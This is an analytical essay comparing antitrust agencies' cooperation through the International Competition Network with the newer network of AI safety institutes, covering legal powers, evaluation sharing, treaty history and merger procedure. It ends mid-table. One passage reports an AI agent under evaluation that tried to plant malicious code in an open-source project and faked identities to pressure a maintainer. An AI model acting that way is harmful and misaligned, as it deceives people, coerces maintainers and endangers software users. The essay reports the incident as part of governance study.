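# Antitrust agency networks as a model for cooperation among AI safety institutes

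## The two kinds of agency and their networks

Competition authorities are public agencies that enforce competition law (antitrust law, in American usage) against cartels, abuse of market power and harmful mergers. More than a hundred jurisdictions have one. They apply different statutes and answer to different governments, but they deal with many of the same multinational companies. Over the past few decades they have aligned much of their procedure without a treaty. Their main forum is the International Competition Network (ICN), a voluntary body formed in October 2001 that issues non-binding recommendations.

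A younger and much smaller network connects AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced AI models and develop the science of testing them. Like antitrust agencies, the institutes deal with a handful of global companies under different national laws and without a treaty. How much they can learn from the antitrust record depends on whether agencies with different laws can act consistently towards the same global companies without a treaty requiring it.

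### What competition authorities do

In most jurisdictions with merger control, companies planning a merger above a certain size must notify the authority and wait. The authority can clear the deal, clear it on conditions (often the sale of an overlapping business) or block it, though in the United States the agencies must ask a court to block it. Cartel work is closer to policing because competitors who fix prices or divide up customers hide the evidence. Authorities search offices, demand documents and offer leniency to the first member that confesses. Abuse of dominance concerns a single powerful firm, for instance one that forces buyers of a product they need to take a second product as well. All of this work relies on legal powers. The European Commission, for example, can fine a company just for withholding documents, and can fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for a cartel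 or an abuse.

Several authorities can claim jurisdiction over the same conduct because of the effects doctrine, under which a state may apply its competition law to conduct abroad that has substantial effects on its own market. A US appeals court adopted the rule in 1945 in *Alcoa*, a case about a Canadian company's part in a foreign aluminium cartel. The EU's Court of Justice accepted a version of it in 2017 in a case about the chipmaker Intel. Two American manufacturers with customers in Europe, Japan and Brazil may therefore need clearance in all of those places before merging.

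### Procedural and substantive convergence

Agencies that meet repeatedly about the same companies can converge in their procedures, their decisions, or both. Procedural convergence means they adopt similar steps, deadlines, thresholds and safeguards, whatever they decide on the merits. Substantive convergence means they adopt similar legal tests, so the same facts lead to the same decision.

Antitrust agencies can stay in contact while reviewing the same merger and still reach opposite decisions, as they did when General Electric tried to buy Honeywell, another American manufacturer. The companies announced the deal in October 2000, and it could not close until both the US Department of Justice and the European Commission had reviewed it. The two reviews ran over much the same months, and the agencies' staff kept in touch. In May 2001 the Department cleared the deal on conditions, chiefly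 the sale of Honeywell's helicopter engine business. In July the Commission prohibited it. Under EU law at the time, the Commission had to ask whether a merger would create or strengthen a dominant position, and its officials concluded that General Electric could use its strength in jet engines and aircraft leasing to promote Honeywell's avionics and drive out rivals. American officials had to ask whether the merger would substantially lessen competition, and they regarded cheaper bundles of engines and avionics as a gain for customers.

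The agencies had been in contact, so neither decision came as a complete surprise to the other side, but they did not reach agreement. It took legislation to bring the substantive rules closer together, and in 2004 the EU replaced its dominance test with one nearer to the American wording.

The distinction also applies fairly well to AI. Two institutes could run the same test on the same model with the same settings and get the same score, but their governments could still disagree about whether that score is a reason to delay a release.

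### What AI safety institutes do

The UK and the US announced the first AI safety institutes in November 2023, around the time of the UK's summit at Bletchley Park. Japan followed in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) described these three as technical government bodies with a mandate for the safety of advanced AI but no regulatory powers. Their staff do research, draft guidance and standards, and work with companies and other governments. Most of this work relates to evaluations.

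An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, tends to do or can be made to do. The UK institute's early evaluations tested whether models could help with cyberattacks, had expert-level knowledge of chemistry and biology that could be used for harm, and could carry out long sequences of actions that people might find hard to control. The institute also tested how easily users could get round a model's safeguards, which is known as jailbreaking.

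To evaluate a model, testers work out what they want to know, choose or write tasks, decide which tools and how much computing time the model gets, run it on the tasks and score the output. They also adjust prompts and settings until the model performs about as well as it can, a step called elicitation, because a low score may otherwise reflect a poorly run test. Each of these choices can change the result, so two competent teams can easily report different figures for the same model.

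*What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) explains that in such tests, evaluators of the most advanced models often reduce the safeguards and supply tools and open internet access, because those conditions bring out capabilities that ordinary testing would miss. One of these tests went wrong at the UK institute in July 2026, when an AI agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake identities to press a maintainer into approving it. The institute's own team discovered the behaviour and published an account of it.

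The institutes differ considerably in size and ambition. In 2024 Araujo and colleagues put the UK institute's funding at about £100 million until 2030 and the American institute's at $10 million for 2024 and 2025. Japan's institute had announced that it would do no research and development and would draw on evaluations from partners abroad. A network is more useful to such an institute than to one that can build its own tests, so the better-equipped institutes have more say over which tests the others use.

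### How the AI institutes' network came about

The network's founding document is the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), a short declaration from the AI summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. Ten countries and the European Union signed it, announcing a "shared ambition" to develop an international network. They listed steps that cooperation "may include": sharing information about models and their risks, monitoring harms and safety incidents, exchanging or jointly creating evaluations and data sets, and setting up common technical resources. Several items are qualified with "where appropriate" or "as appropriate". None of the steps concerns enforcement, and the signatories took on no obligations.

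Germany and Italy signed in Seoul but were not among the network's initial members, while Kenya, which had not signed, joined through an American announcement that September, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. The ten members are the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, France, the European Union, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Kenya and Australia. China is not a member, and neither is India, although India has an institute.

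The international network of AI safety institutes first met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024, with the United States as inaugural chair. ANSI's *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024) reported that the members chose to begin with the risks of synthetic content, the testing of foundation models (large general-purpose models on which other products are built) and risk assessment for advanced systems.

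After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK took over as Network Coordinator. The UK government's press release, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, presented the change as a renewed focus on the science of measurement. The new name omits the word "safety", which the American and British institutes had already dropped from their names earlier in 2025. The Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the British one became the AI Security Institute.

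The new name suggests that members are committed to agreeing on how to measure, but not on what anyone should do about the measurements. Their work since then fits that reading. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) records that the members, still ten in number, met in Seoul in July 2026 as they completed their first joint best-practice document, which offers guidance to evaluators outside government.

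### Which members have legal powers

Antitrust agencies want to review mergers before they close, just as AI safety institutes want to test models before they are released. A company planning a large merger has to file with the agency because the law forbids it to close the deal otherwise. Most AI institutes have no similar law that requires developers to submit models before release.

| Member | Body | Can it compel access to a model? | Can it penalise a developer? |
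|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute | No | No |
| United States | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | No | No |
| European Union | AI Office of the European Commission | Yes | Yes, since August 2026 |
| Japan | AI Safety Institute | No | No |
| Singapore | AI Safety Institute, based on the Digital Trust Centre | No | No |
| Korea | AI Safety Institute | No, but the science minister can investigate | No, but the ministry can fine |

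Britain's institute relies on the goodwill of developers, and only legislation could change that (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, November 2026). American policy moved closer to routine testing in 2026 but kept it voluntary. A presidential order asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release (Cameron, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, 2026). The order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). Officials completed the testing framework in August but had still not published it in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

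Japan passed an AI law in 2025, but Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, described it as relying on guidance and cooperation instead of penalties. Singapore's government made an existing research centre its AI safety institute in May 2024. Park classed Singapore among the countries that regulate AI sector by sector, so it has no general AI statute that could give the centre its own powers.

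The EU AI Office is the clear exception. It represents the EU in the network and does some of the same technical work as the institutes, but it also regulates makers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. *EU AI법 집행 본격화* (이 and 남, 2026) reports that its powers over them take effect in August 2026. The Act applies to companies that sell into the EU wherever they are headquartered, much as competition authorities claim jurisdiction under the effects doctrine.

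Korea is harder to classify because its AI Basic Act, which came fully into force on 22 January 2026, provides for both an institute and penalties. But the Act separates the two, which distinguishes Korea from the EU. In the version that the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026) promulgated that month, Article 12 places the institute among the bodies that support policy, while Articles 40 and 43 cover investigations and fines respectively. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), by the American technology think tank ITIF, summarises the institute's tasks as analysing risks, developing evaluation standards and techniques, and cooperating internationally. The minister holds the power to investigate, according to the law firm Shin & Kim's note on the bill that the National Assembly passed in December 2024. The maximum fine in that bill was 30 million won, roughly 20,000 US dollars, which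 is negligible for a large AI developer.

Companies can be penalized for refusing a government inspection or defying a corrective order, according to *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cooley. But the government planned a grace period of at least a year in which it would neither investigate nor impose sanctions, Asia News Network reported in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. Korea thus has an AI regulator and a separate AI testing institute under one ministry.

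Whether institutes should have powers is disputed. Araujo and colleagues saw advantages in not having them, as the first institutes stayed small, recruited well and avoided some of the politics of regulation. They also thought that being part of government helped the institutes negotiate access to models, since a company's refusal might lead to stricter measures. Wählisch gave more weight to the disadvantages. An institute can identify a dangerous capability but be unable to make the company strengthen its safeguards or delay a release. If it criticises a developer too forcefully, it may also lose access to the next model. Both accounts are plausible, and they may describe different stages, since an implied threat of regulation weakens the longer no regulation follows.

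Germany now has to choose what kind of AI Security Institute to build. Its National Security Council decided in June 2026 to found one, two years after Germany signed the Seoul statement. Bitkom, the country's digital industry association, wants a research body that focuses on threats from the most advanced models and has no regulatory role. Wählisch argued that the government must decide which authority can demand corrective action when the institute finds a serious threat, and when the EU AI Office must be involved. In September the government had yet to settle many such questions.

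### Methods, results and findings

AI institutes can share several kinds of information. Suppose an institute tests whether a new model could guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen. The questions, scoring rules and settings are its *method*. The percentage of questions the model answered correctly with its safeguards off is a *result*. If the result contradicts what the developer told a regulator, or reveals a risk that the law required the developer to reduce, it becomes an *enforcement-relevant finding*, which a regulator could use to open a case, demand a change or impose a penalty.

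Methods are the easiest to share, because an institute that has written a test can usually give it to others. CSIS compared agreed methods to a common measuring stick on which each government would mark the level of safety it requires, based on its own tolerance for risk. Procedures would converge while substance stayed open, much as in the ICN. But publishing a detailed test for dangerous knowledge can spread some of that knowledge. In early 2026 the members still regarded what evaluators should share as an open question, according to AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Canada's institute has since argued for as much openness as possible while withholding hazardous data sets and jailbreaking techniques.

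Test results are harder to share, because they usually come from access that a company granted on its own terms. Competition authorities have a similar problem with merger files, which are full of business secrets. They often solve it by asking the company for a waiver, which is written consent to show the material to another agency. Companies seeking clearance in several jurisdictions tend to agree because they want the reviews to finish together. An AI developer has less reason to agree if its model doesn't need clearance. Wählisch observed that companies can cite government testing in their own reports on a model without disclosing what the testers found or how the company responded.

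Enforcement-relevant findings also require someone who can act on them. When one competition authority passes evidence to another, both have investigators, legal powers and courts that review their decisions. Of the six AI bodies in the table, only the EU AI Office could itself impose a penalty based on a finding. Korea's institute would have to hand its findings to the ministry. The British and American institutes test models that developers lend them voluntarily, and a developer would have an obvious reason to stop lending if the London institute's findings were used in a penalty case in Brussels.

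## Why competition treaty talks failed and an agency network succeeded them

Between 1948 and 2004, governments tried several times to agree on international competition rules but never reached a binding global agreement. The ICN began during the last of these attempts and became the main global forum for competition policy after that attempt failed.

### From Havana to Cancún

In 1948 states negotiated the Havana Charter to found an International Trade Organization. One chapter covered anticompetitive practices by private and public companies, and Anderson, Kovacic and colleagues called it surprisingly comprehensive in *Competition Policy and the Global Economy* (2020). The US Congress never approved the charter, and governments gave up on the organisation. In *Antitrust Law in Global Markets* (2012), the legal scholar Anu Bradford noted that competing priorities had weakened American support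 for the organisation as a whole, so Congress was not judging the competition chapter alone.

In 1980 the UN General Assembly adopted a collection of principles and rules on restrictive business practices, known as the UN Set. Under the Set, countries should pass competition laws and companies should refrain from such practices, but it is not legally binding on either. A group of government experts meets every year under UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, to discuss the subject. Bradford considered UNCTAD's influence on competition law marginal, apart from its training and technical help.

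A group of scholars went much further in 1993, proposing a Draft International Antitrust Code and a world antitrust authority. Governments never created the authority. American officials in particular distrusted the idea of a world code. Roscoe Starek, a member of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said in 1995 that many policymakers feared rules set at the lowest common denominator. A text that every government could accept would probably be weaker than American law, and governments with poor enforcement could cite it as proof that they were doing enough.

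The World Trade Organization (WTO) set up a working group on trade and competition in 1996 at the EU's request. The EU was comfortable handling competition policy in a trade body because its competition law began partly as a way to stop companies from rebuilding the trade barriers that governments were removing. American officials did not want trade negotiators to bargain over antitrust.

WTO ministers agreed at Doha in November 2001 to open negotiations on competition. Supporters narrowed their proposals to try to win over more countries. Early versions included a ban on hardcore cartels, such as secret price-fixing agreements. According to Bradford, the last version contained no substantive rules and only extended the general WTO principles of transparency and equal treatment of foreign firms to competition law.

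Many developing countries opposed even this, and their opposition was the main reason the talks broke down at the ministerial meeting in Cancún in September 2003. They would have had to pay for new laws, trained staff and enforcement, and some were too poor even to keep a diplomat at the WTO. They also suspected that richer countries mainly wanted access to their markets. Developed countries spoke of a level playing field for multinationals, while developing countries replied that their small firms needed protection to compete with them at all.

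In August 2004 the WTO's General Council dropped competition from the Doha agenda. Anderson and colleagues pointed out that the decision ruled out only work "towards negotiations" during the Doha Round, so members could still have used the working group for study and discussion. The group still existed in 2020 but was inactive.

### What states stood to gain and lose

Treaty talks can fail because each government expects the others to cheat. In *Antitrust and International Regulatory Federalism*, the law professor Andrew Guzman (2001) argued that a country's trade balance can give it a reason to cheat in competition law. A country that imports more than it exports can gain by being too strict, because foreign producers bear most of the cost. A net exporter can gain by being too lenient, because foreign customers pay the higher prices.

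Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two countries each score 3 if both apply unbiased rules and 2 if neither does. If only one cheats, it scores 4 and the other scores 1. Each country then scores higher by cheating, whatever the other does, so an agreement needs someone to enforce it. The WTO was an attractive place for competition rules because it has a system for settling disputes.

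Bradford disputed this diagnosis in *International Antitrust Negotiations and the False Hope of the WTO* (2007). She argued that states would often have been willing to align their rules but could not agree on which rules to adopt. Suppose the US and the EU each score 1 while their rules differ. If both adopt one side's rules, that side scores 3 and the other scores 2. Both prefer either deal to none, but each holds out for its own rules. Once they agree, neither has a reason to break the deal, because a side that returns to its old rules alone drops back to 1. The WTO's power to enforce agreements would have added little, since the difficulty was in reaching one.

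Other scholars also doubt that trade flows distort competition law as much as Guzman supposed. Trade balances shift too often for legislatures to keep rewriting the law around them. Roughly half of developed countries' imports are inputs for domestic firms, so treating foreign suppliers harshly also hurts companies at home. A lenient exporting country cannot fully protect its firms, because the effects doctrine lets importing countries prosecute them.

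Guzman recognised that a common standard would leave some countries worse off, and he proposed that the winners compensate them with concessions elsewhere in WTO negotiations. Bradford replied that nobody could identify the winners in advance, because gains and losses would depend on future cases. A country whose companies were defendants in one case might have consumers who were victims in the next. Governments also had an incentive to exaggerate their expected losses to get better terms, which made it even harder to work out who should compensate whom.

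The dispute over whose rules to adopt explains the position of the US and the EU better than it explains what happened at Cancún. Bradford's second explanation, which she called deadlock, fits the developing countries there more closely. Some governments expected the burdens of an agreement to outweigh its benefits, so it was rational for them to keep things as they were.

The larger economies could also manage without an agreement. They could already apply their own laws to foreign companies, and a merger that one large jurisdiction prohibits usually cannot go ahead anywhere. The strictest major authority therefore tends to set the standard, so there is little risk that countries will compete by weakening their rules. Filing the same merger in many countries did cost companies extra, but the amount was small compared with the total cost of a deal. Governments had to weigh the modest gains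 from an agreement against years of negotiation among more than 150 WTO members, when the previous round had taken eight years.

### The case for binding rules

The argument that countries can manage without a treaty works best for countries with large markets and well-funded authorities. Export cartels, which fix prices only for customers abroad, show its limits. Some countries exempt these cartels from their own competition law because the harm falls elsewhere. The importing country can prosecute in theory, but it may lack investigators, be unable to obtain evidence held in the cartel's home country, or have no effective way to collect a fine. The US and the EU have little reason to pursue a cartel that does no harm in their own markets, so sometimes no authority takes action.

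Eleanor Fox, an American antitrust scholar, wanted countries to give up measures whose harm to the world perceptibly outweighs the benefit to their own citizens. Critics answered that such harm is hard to measure and that a government's first duty is to its own people. Other supporters of a treaty hoped to start with weak commitments and strengthen them over time. Bradford thought the WTO poorly suited to that, because each revision would require another negotiation among all its members.

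Anderson and colleagues argued more recently for returning to the WTO. In their view, many of the hardest conflicts come from subsidies, state-owned companies and industrial policy, which competition officials have no authority to change, so political leaders would have to settle them. Conditions had also improved since the failed talks. About 60 WTO members had competition laws in 1999, while more than 130 countries had them by 2020, and many regional trade agreements now include chapters on competition. They suggested a possible ban on hardcore cartels that would bind only the countries that chose to join, like the WTO's agreement on government procurement.

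An opt-in agreement does not have to satisfy every WTO member, a requirement that caused much of the difficulty at Doha and Cancún. But it would help poorer importing countries only if the countries where cartels are based also joined, and those countries have the least to gain. Anderson and colleagues accepted that progress would have to wait for a better political climate.

### How the ICN works

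The American alternative to a treaty came partly from the International Competition Policy Advisory Committee, which advised the US Attorney General. Its final report in 2000 favoured voluntary cooperation. That September Joel Klein, then head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, raised the idea of a "global competition initiative" at a conference in Brussels.

Fifteen agencies founded the ICN in October 2001, a month before the Doha meeting, according to *One network's effect* (2011) by Maria Coppola, who worked on the network for the FTC. Some accounts give the number of founders as 14, probably because they count jurisdictions rather than agencies. Both US federal antitrust agencies, the FTC and the Justice Department's antitrust division, were founders.

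The network's members are agencies rather than states, so officials who investigate cartels and review mergers write the recommendations. The agencies adopt these by consensus, without needing parliaments to ratify them. Agencies could endorse practices that their national laws did not yet follow, as several did with the early recommendations on merger procedure. Mary Catherine Lucey's *In the absence of global antitrust law* (2021) describes the aim as standardisation, which leaves room for national laws to differ.

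The ICN has no headquarters. Members do most of their work by email and online calls, and meet at an annual conference and specialist workshops. The network began without a permanent secretariat, although its recent notices list a secretariat contact alongside the chair's office. A steering group approves a work plan each year. Andreas Mundt, head of the German authority, chaired the group from 2013 until May 2025, when Andrea Marván of Mexico's authority took over.

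Five working groups produce most of the material. They cover cartels, mergers, the conduct of dominant firms, agency management, and advocacy (persuading governments and the public of the value of competition). Private lawyers, economists, academics, and business and consumer representatives take part as non-governmental advisers, and Lucey has been one. Coppola thought the merger recommendations were more legitimate because these advisers had helped draft them. Lawyers who file the same merger in many countries also know from experience where the procedures clash.

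The network grew quickly because new agencies could join through a simple application. It had 80 members by 2003 and 117 by 2011. It now has more than 140, according to the International Competition Network's *ICN Work Plans 2026* (2026).

The United States still takes part in the International Competition Network. The head of the FTC and the then head of the Justice Department's antitrust division both spoke at its annual conference in Edinburgh in May 2025, and the Justice Department contributed to a webinar on whistleblowers in March 2026. But neither American agency is among the 20 that co-chair the working groups, according to the network's *Statement of Achievements 2025/2026* (2026).

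India's competition authority co-chairs the ICN's working group on cartels, and Hong Kong's co-chairs the one on running an agency. Mainland China's authority stayed out of the ICN for at least the network's first two decades, and no mainland agency co-chairs a working group today.

### How the AI institutes' network compares

| Feature | ICN | AI institutes' network |
|---|---|---|
| Founders | Competition agencies, October 2001 | Governments at the Seoul summit, May 2024 |
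| Members | More than 140 agencies | Nine countries and the EU, through their institutes or similar bodies |
| Decisions | Consensus on non-binding recommendations | No formal procedure as of November 2024 |
| Leadership | Steering group, with a chair from Mexico's authority | The UK as Network Coordinator |
| Main work | Five working groups with annual plans | Joint work on measurement and evaluation |
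| Major states outside | Mainland China, for at least the first two decades | China and India |

Shortly before the AI network's first meeting, *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) described it as a gathering of different bodies, not yet an organisation in its own right. The network had no formal rules on membership or decision-making. The paper proposed a small secretariat, with permanent seats probably going to the UK and the US and rotating seats for other members, as well as standing and temporary working groups. Britain's role as coordinator provides some of the continuity that a secretariat would. The ICN's history suggests that a network can remain informal and still produce useful work, provided someone plans that work each year and a named agency leads each project.

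The ICN grew more than fivefold in its first two years, but the AI network has stayed at ten members, partly because few countries have an AI institute. The material members share is also more sensitive. A new ICN member receives manuals and advice that are mostly public, whereas a new AI institute might receive tests for cyberattack skills. Adan and colleagues therefore suggested three levels of membership, with full access only for countries that have established institutes and strong cybersecurity.

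They also suggested that individual Chinese researchers, university centres and research organisations could join at a lower level if members did not want to admit the Chinese government. China's absence is a bigger problem for the AI network than for the ICN, because a competition authority can review a Chinese merger under its own law whether or not China belongs to a network. An AI institute that relies on voluntary access has no comparable way to make a Chinese developer hand over an unreleased model.

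Many law firms and companies deal with competition authorities, so no single outside adviser has much control over what the ICN recommends. But only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models, and the institutes test those companies' products. Adan and colleagues would admit AI companies only as observers in particular working groups, to limit the risk that they would influence the institutes too much. Academics and independent evaluators would resemble the ICN's economists more than the developers would.

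Bradford's analysis also helps show which AI agreements a voluntary network could sustain. If institutes agree on how to run a test, they all gain comparable results, even though each might prefer its own test as the standard. An agreement to delay the release of a dangerous model would be harder to sustain, because a government might help its own developers by letting them release first. This is closer to a prisoner's dilemma, so such an agreement would probably need some form of enforcement.

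The ICN could also accept slow progress because its leading members had their own laws to rely on. Most AI institutes have no such laws.

### Whether institute officials can deal with each other directly

*Assessing Theories of Global Governance* (Bradford, 2003) describes how specialised agencies can cooperate without their heads of government arranging every step. Political leaders can monitor such contacts only imperfectly, because the agencies have the expertise and control much of the information. Antitrust agencies also handle their own cases, with considerable legal discretion over what to investigate and which remedies to seek, so two agencies reviewing the same merger can coordinate without asking their ministers to negotiate.

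AI institutes have the expertise and often hold information about unreleased models that nobody else in government has. Many are also part of ministries. The British institute belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and the American one to the Commerce Department's standards agency.

That alone does not rule out direct cooperation. The Justice Department's antitrust division is also part of a government department, and it helped found the ICN. The FTC was once more independent of the president, but a Supreme Court decision has since left it as beholden to the White House as the Justice Department, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Defends Overlapping Antitrust Authorities*. Both agencies still have their own legal duties and cases.

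The British and American institutes have less of this protection because they have no enforcement cases and depend more on current government policy. Ministers can change the institutes' priorities without amending a competition statute or dropping a court case.

Institute staff can work together on test design more freely than they can exchange results. Some findings affect national security, as Adan and colleagues noted, and governments may not want to share those with every member.

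## How recommended practices changed merger procedure

One of the ICN's first projects dealt with merger procedure, the rules on which mergers companies must report, to which authorities and by when. The network adopted its first merger recommendations in September 2002. Officials, lawyers and economists have since measured several times how closely national systems follow them, so merger procedure offers unusually good evidence of how far a network can change rules it has no power to enforce.

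### How the ICN drafted the practices

Only a handful of jurisdictions had merger control in 1990, but about 60 had it by 2000. Coppola and her FTC colleague Cynthia Lagdameo called the resulting procedures a "spaghetti bowl" in their chapter of *The International Competition Network at Ten* (Lugard, 2011). A company buying a multinational rival might have to file in dozens of countries. Some countries used worldwide sales to decide whether a filing was required, while others used market shares. Some required companies to file within seven days of signing the contract, and others refused to accept a filing before signing. According to *Surveying the Surveys*, an essay by Anderson and Culliford, two lawyers who helped draft later revisions of the recommended practices, authorities also spent staff time on mergers with almost no local effect, and mismatched timetables made it harder for them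 to work together on the same deal.

Fourteen agencies and more than 30 outside advisers set out to write common recommendations. They first surveyed agencies and advisers about existing practices and the reasons for them. Where they found enough agreement, they wrote a recommended practice. Once the members had adopted it, the drafters pressed for national systems to follow it. Other ICN working groups later copied this method. The drafters could also draw on the American advisory committee's 2000 report, a survey of what multiple filings cost companies, and proposals from business groups.

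Each practice has a short rule followed by longer comments with most of the detail. Some members approved practices that conflicted with their own laws, including Germany, Italy, South Korea and Spain, which all played leading parts in the drafting group. An agency gave up little by agreeing, since this did not commit it to a date for reform. Often it could not have promised one, because thresholds and deadlines are usually written into statutes that only a legislature can change.

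The ICN adopted three practices in 2002, on nexus, thresholds and timing, and ten more by 2005. In 2017 it added a definition of a merger and moved the thresholds into the practice on nexus, so the current *Recommended Practices for Merger Notification & Review Procedures* (2002) still has 13 headings.

### What the practices recommend

Under the ICN's recommended practice on nexus, an authority should claim jurisdiction only over mergers with a "material nexus" to its territory, meaning a significant and direct economic connection. A country can meet this standard by requiring significant local sales or assets from at least two of the merging parties. It can instead look only at the business being acquired, but it should then set a substantially higher threshold. If a conglomerate sells one division, only that division's sales should count, because the seller keeps the rest of the group.

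Under the 2017 revision of the recommended practices, a buyer's local sales alone should never be enough to require notification of a merger. The original practices had allowed a narrow exception, intended for a dominant local firm that buys a foreign company before it can become a competitor. Competition Policy International (2017) described the removal of this exception as a significant change.

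Thresholds should also use figures that companies already have, such as sales or assets. Market share is a poor test because nobody can calculate it without first defining the market. Two makers of sparkling water may have a large share of the sparkling water market but a tiny share of the soft drink market. How to define the market is often the central dispute in a merger review, and a market-share threshold forces companies to answer that question before they know whether they have to file.

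Companies should be able to file once they can show a good-faith intention to merge, for instance with a letter of intent. If the law bars them from closing the deal before clearance, they have a strong reason to file promptly, so the authority doesn't need a filing deadline. Without such deadlines, companies can arrange for several reviews to run at the same time.

Authorities should finish an initial review within six weeks and be able to finish an extended one within six months. Simple cases should move faster, since most mergers raise no competition problem. Anderson and Culliford noted that in 2019 the European Commission used its simplified procedure to clear about 78% of the mergers it received.

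Under the practice on fairness, merging companies should be able to learn the authority's concerns and answer them before it decides against the deal. Foreign companies should be treated at least as favourably as domestic ones, customers and competitors should be able to comment, and a separate body such as a court should be able to review a prohibition while the ruling can still affect the deal. Authorities should also protect business secrets, partly because companies that fear disclosure will withhold information. The same ICN group wrote a model waiver for companies willing to let authorities exchange their files.

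### One merger under three thresholds

This invented example shows how much the choice of threshold matters. Suppose a buyer with worldwide sales of €2,000 million acquires a target with sales of €150 million, and they sell in seven countries, A to G. The table shows where the companies would have to file if all seven countries used the first, second or third of three possible tests.

| Country | Buyer's local sales (€m) | Target's local sales (€m) | Worldwide test: combined worldwide sales above €1,000m | One-company test: either company's local sales above €50m | Two-company test: each company's local sales above €10m |
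|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 90 | File | File | File |
| B | 500 | 40 | File | File | File |
| C | 300 | 15 | File | File | File |
| D | 120 | 4 | File | File | No filing |
| E | 80 | 1 | File | File | No filing |
| F | 60 | 0 | File | File | No filing |
| G | 40 | 0 | File | No filing | No filing |
| **Filings** | | | **7** | **6** | **3** |

Moving from the worldwide test to the two-company test removes four of the seven filings. Customers in F and G lose little protection, because the target sells nothing there and the merger leaves them with the same suppliers. D and E take a slightly larger risk, since sales of four million or one million euros could still matter in a very small market. The ICN's comments allow a country to keep the power to examine mergers below its thresholds, preferably for a limited time so that companies are not left in doubt.

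The one-company test counts only local sales, but it removes just one filing. Country F still requires a filing because the buyer already has large sales there, even though it is acquiring nothing in F.

Brazil made roughly this change from worldwide to local sales. Companies had to notify mergers there if their sales exceeded 400 million reais, and the authorities had applied that figure to worldwide sales. Any large multinational could reach it with hardly any business in Brazil. In the 2005 case *ASC/Krone*, the country's competition tribunal, CADE, reinterpreted the threshold to count only sales in Brazil. It decided later cases the same way, which gave the new reading the force of precedent. The ICN's April 2005 implementation report presented the decision as an example of an agency moving towards the recommended practice on nexus without waiting for new legislation.

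The decision brought Brazil only partly into line with the recommended practices. In 2011 Coppola and Lagdameo still listed it among the countries where one party's sales could be enough to require a filing, and it had also kept a market-share threshold. A tribunal could reinterpret the 400 million reais threshold, but it could not add a sales requirement for a second company. Brazil's legislature added one in a new competition law at the end of 2011.

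### Why agencies followed rules they could ignore

The practices often saved agencies work. Every unnecessary filing takes time that officials could spend on a harmful merger. Agencies could make some changes on their own. In 2003 Mexico's authority reduced the documents it required with a filing and set itself a shorter deadline than the law did. Brazil introduced a fast track for simple cases, and one of its three agencies cut its average time on them from about 40 days to 24. But Brazil's average for all mergers fell only from 246 days to 213 between 2002 and 2004, still longer than the recommended six months.

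Where reform required legislation, Russia's competition authority cited the recommended practices to persuade legislators, and Peru's checked its draft law against them. In 2003 Romania replaced a threshold based on the parties' combined sales with one that also required at least two of them to have more than €4 million of sales in Romania.

An agency could also find its own weak points with the ICN's *Draft Self Assessment Tool* (2018), which pairs questions about a country's rules with examples of conforming answers. One question is whether the thresholds require a local nexus, and a conforming rule might require at least two parties to have local activities. An online version existed from 2011, but it no longer worked when Anderson and Culliford wrote their essay about ten years later.

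Companies and their lawyers applied pressure from outside. The Merger Streamlining Group, a group of businesses, paid for two surveys of how far each country had implemented the practices. Its members included Vodafone, Rio Tinto, Goldman Sachs and General Electric, whose purchase of Honeywell the European Commission had blocked in 2001. The first survey, in 2003, found very mixed results, according to Rowley and Campbell's *Implementation of the International Competition Network's Recommended Practices for Merger Review* (2005). Local lawyers and business associations could use the surveys to show an authority how it compared with others. Officials were sensitive about this, and many objected to the word "compliance", which suggested an obligation, and preferred "conformity".

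Other organisations gave similar advice. In 2005 the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, adopted a recommendation on merger review that closely followed the ICN's practices. The OECD also examined national systems in peer reviews, and its advice to Mexico, Brazil and Poland matched the ICN's. Established agencies used the practices to train newer ones. Officials in Uzbekistan said it helped that the ICN, the OECD and the Asian Development Bank had all given them similar advice.

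For many European countries, the EU mattered more than the ICN's recommendations. EU members and countries hoping to join wanted their merger laws to resemble the EU's.

### What agencies reported about themselves

The 2005 implementation report found that 46% of ICN jurisdictions with merger laws had made or proposed changes toward the recommended practices. The report also drew on contact with 27 agencies, and nearly two-thirds of the reformers interviewed said the practices had played a part in their reforms. But these agencies were chosen largely because they were already reforming, so the interviews are much more useful for learning how reform happened than for estimating how common the ICN's influence was.

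In a 2010 survey, the ICN asked its members how they used its work on mergers, and 54 agencies responded, a little under half of the membership at the time. About 60% of them, or roughly 32 agencies, said its recommended practices had already contributed to change in their merger systems. The figure is limited evidence because agencies that valued the practices were probably more likely to answer, and a "contribution" could mean anything from copying a clause to citing the ICN in a speech.

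The most complete data come from 2016, when the ICN asked every member with merger control to assess its own system against the practices. Eighty of 100 jurisdictions responded within about two months, according to the ICN's *MWG N&P Recommended Practices Member Self-Assessment* (2017). Because the response rate was so high, enthusiastic agencies could distort the results much less than in 2010. Anderson and Culliford compared the answers with those of 57 members surveyed in 2006 and 2007.

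| Feature of the merger system | 2007 survey | 2016 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds require a local nexus | 69% | 91% |
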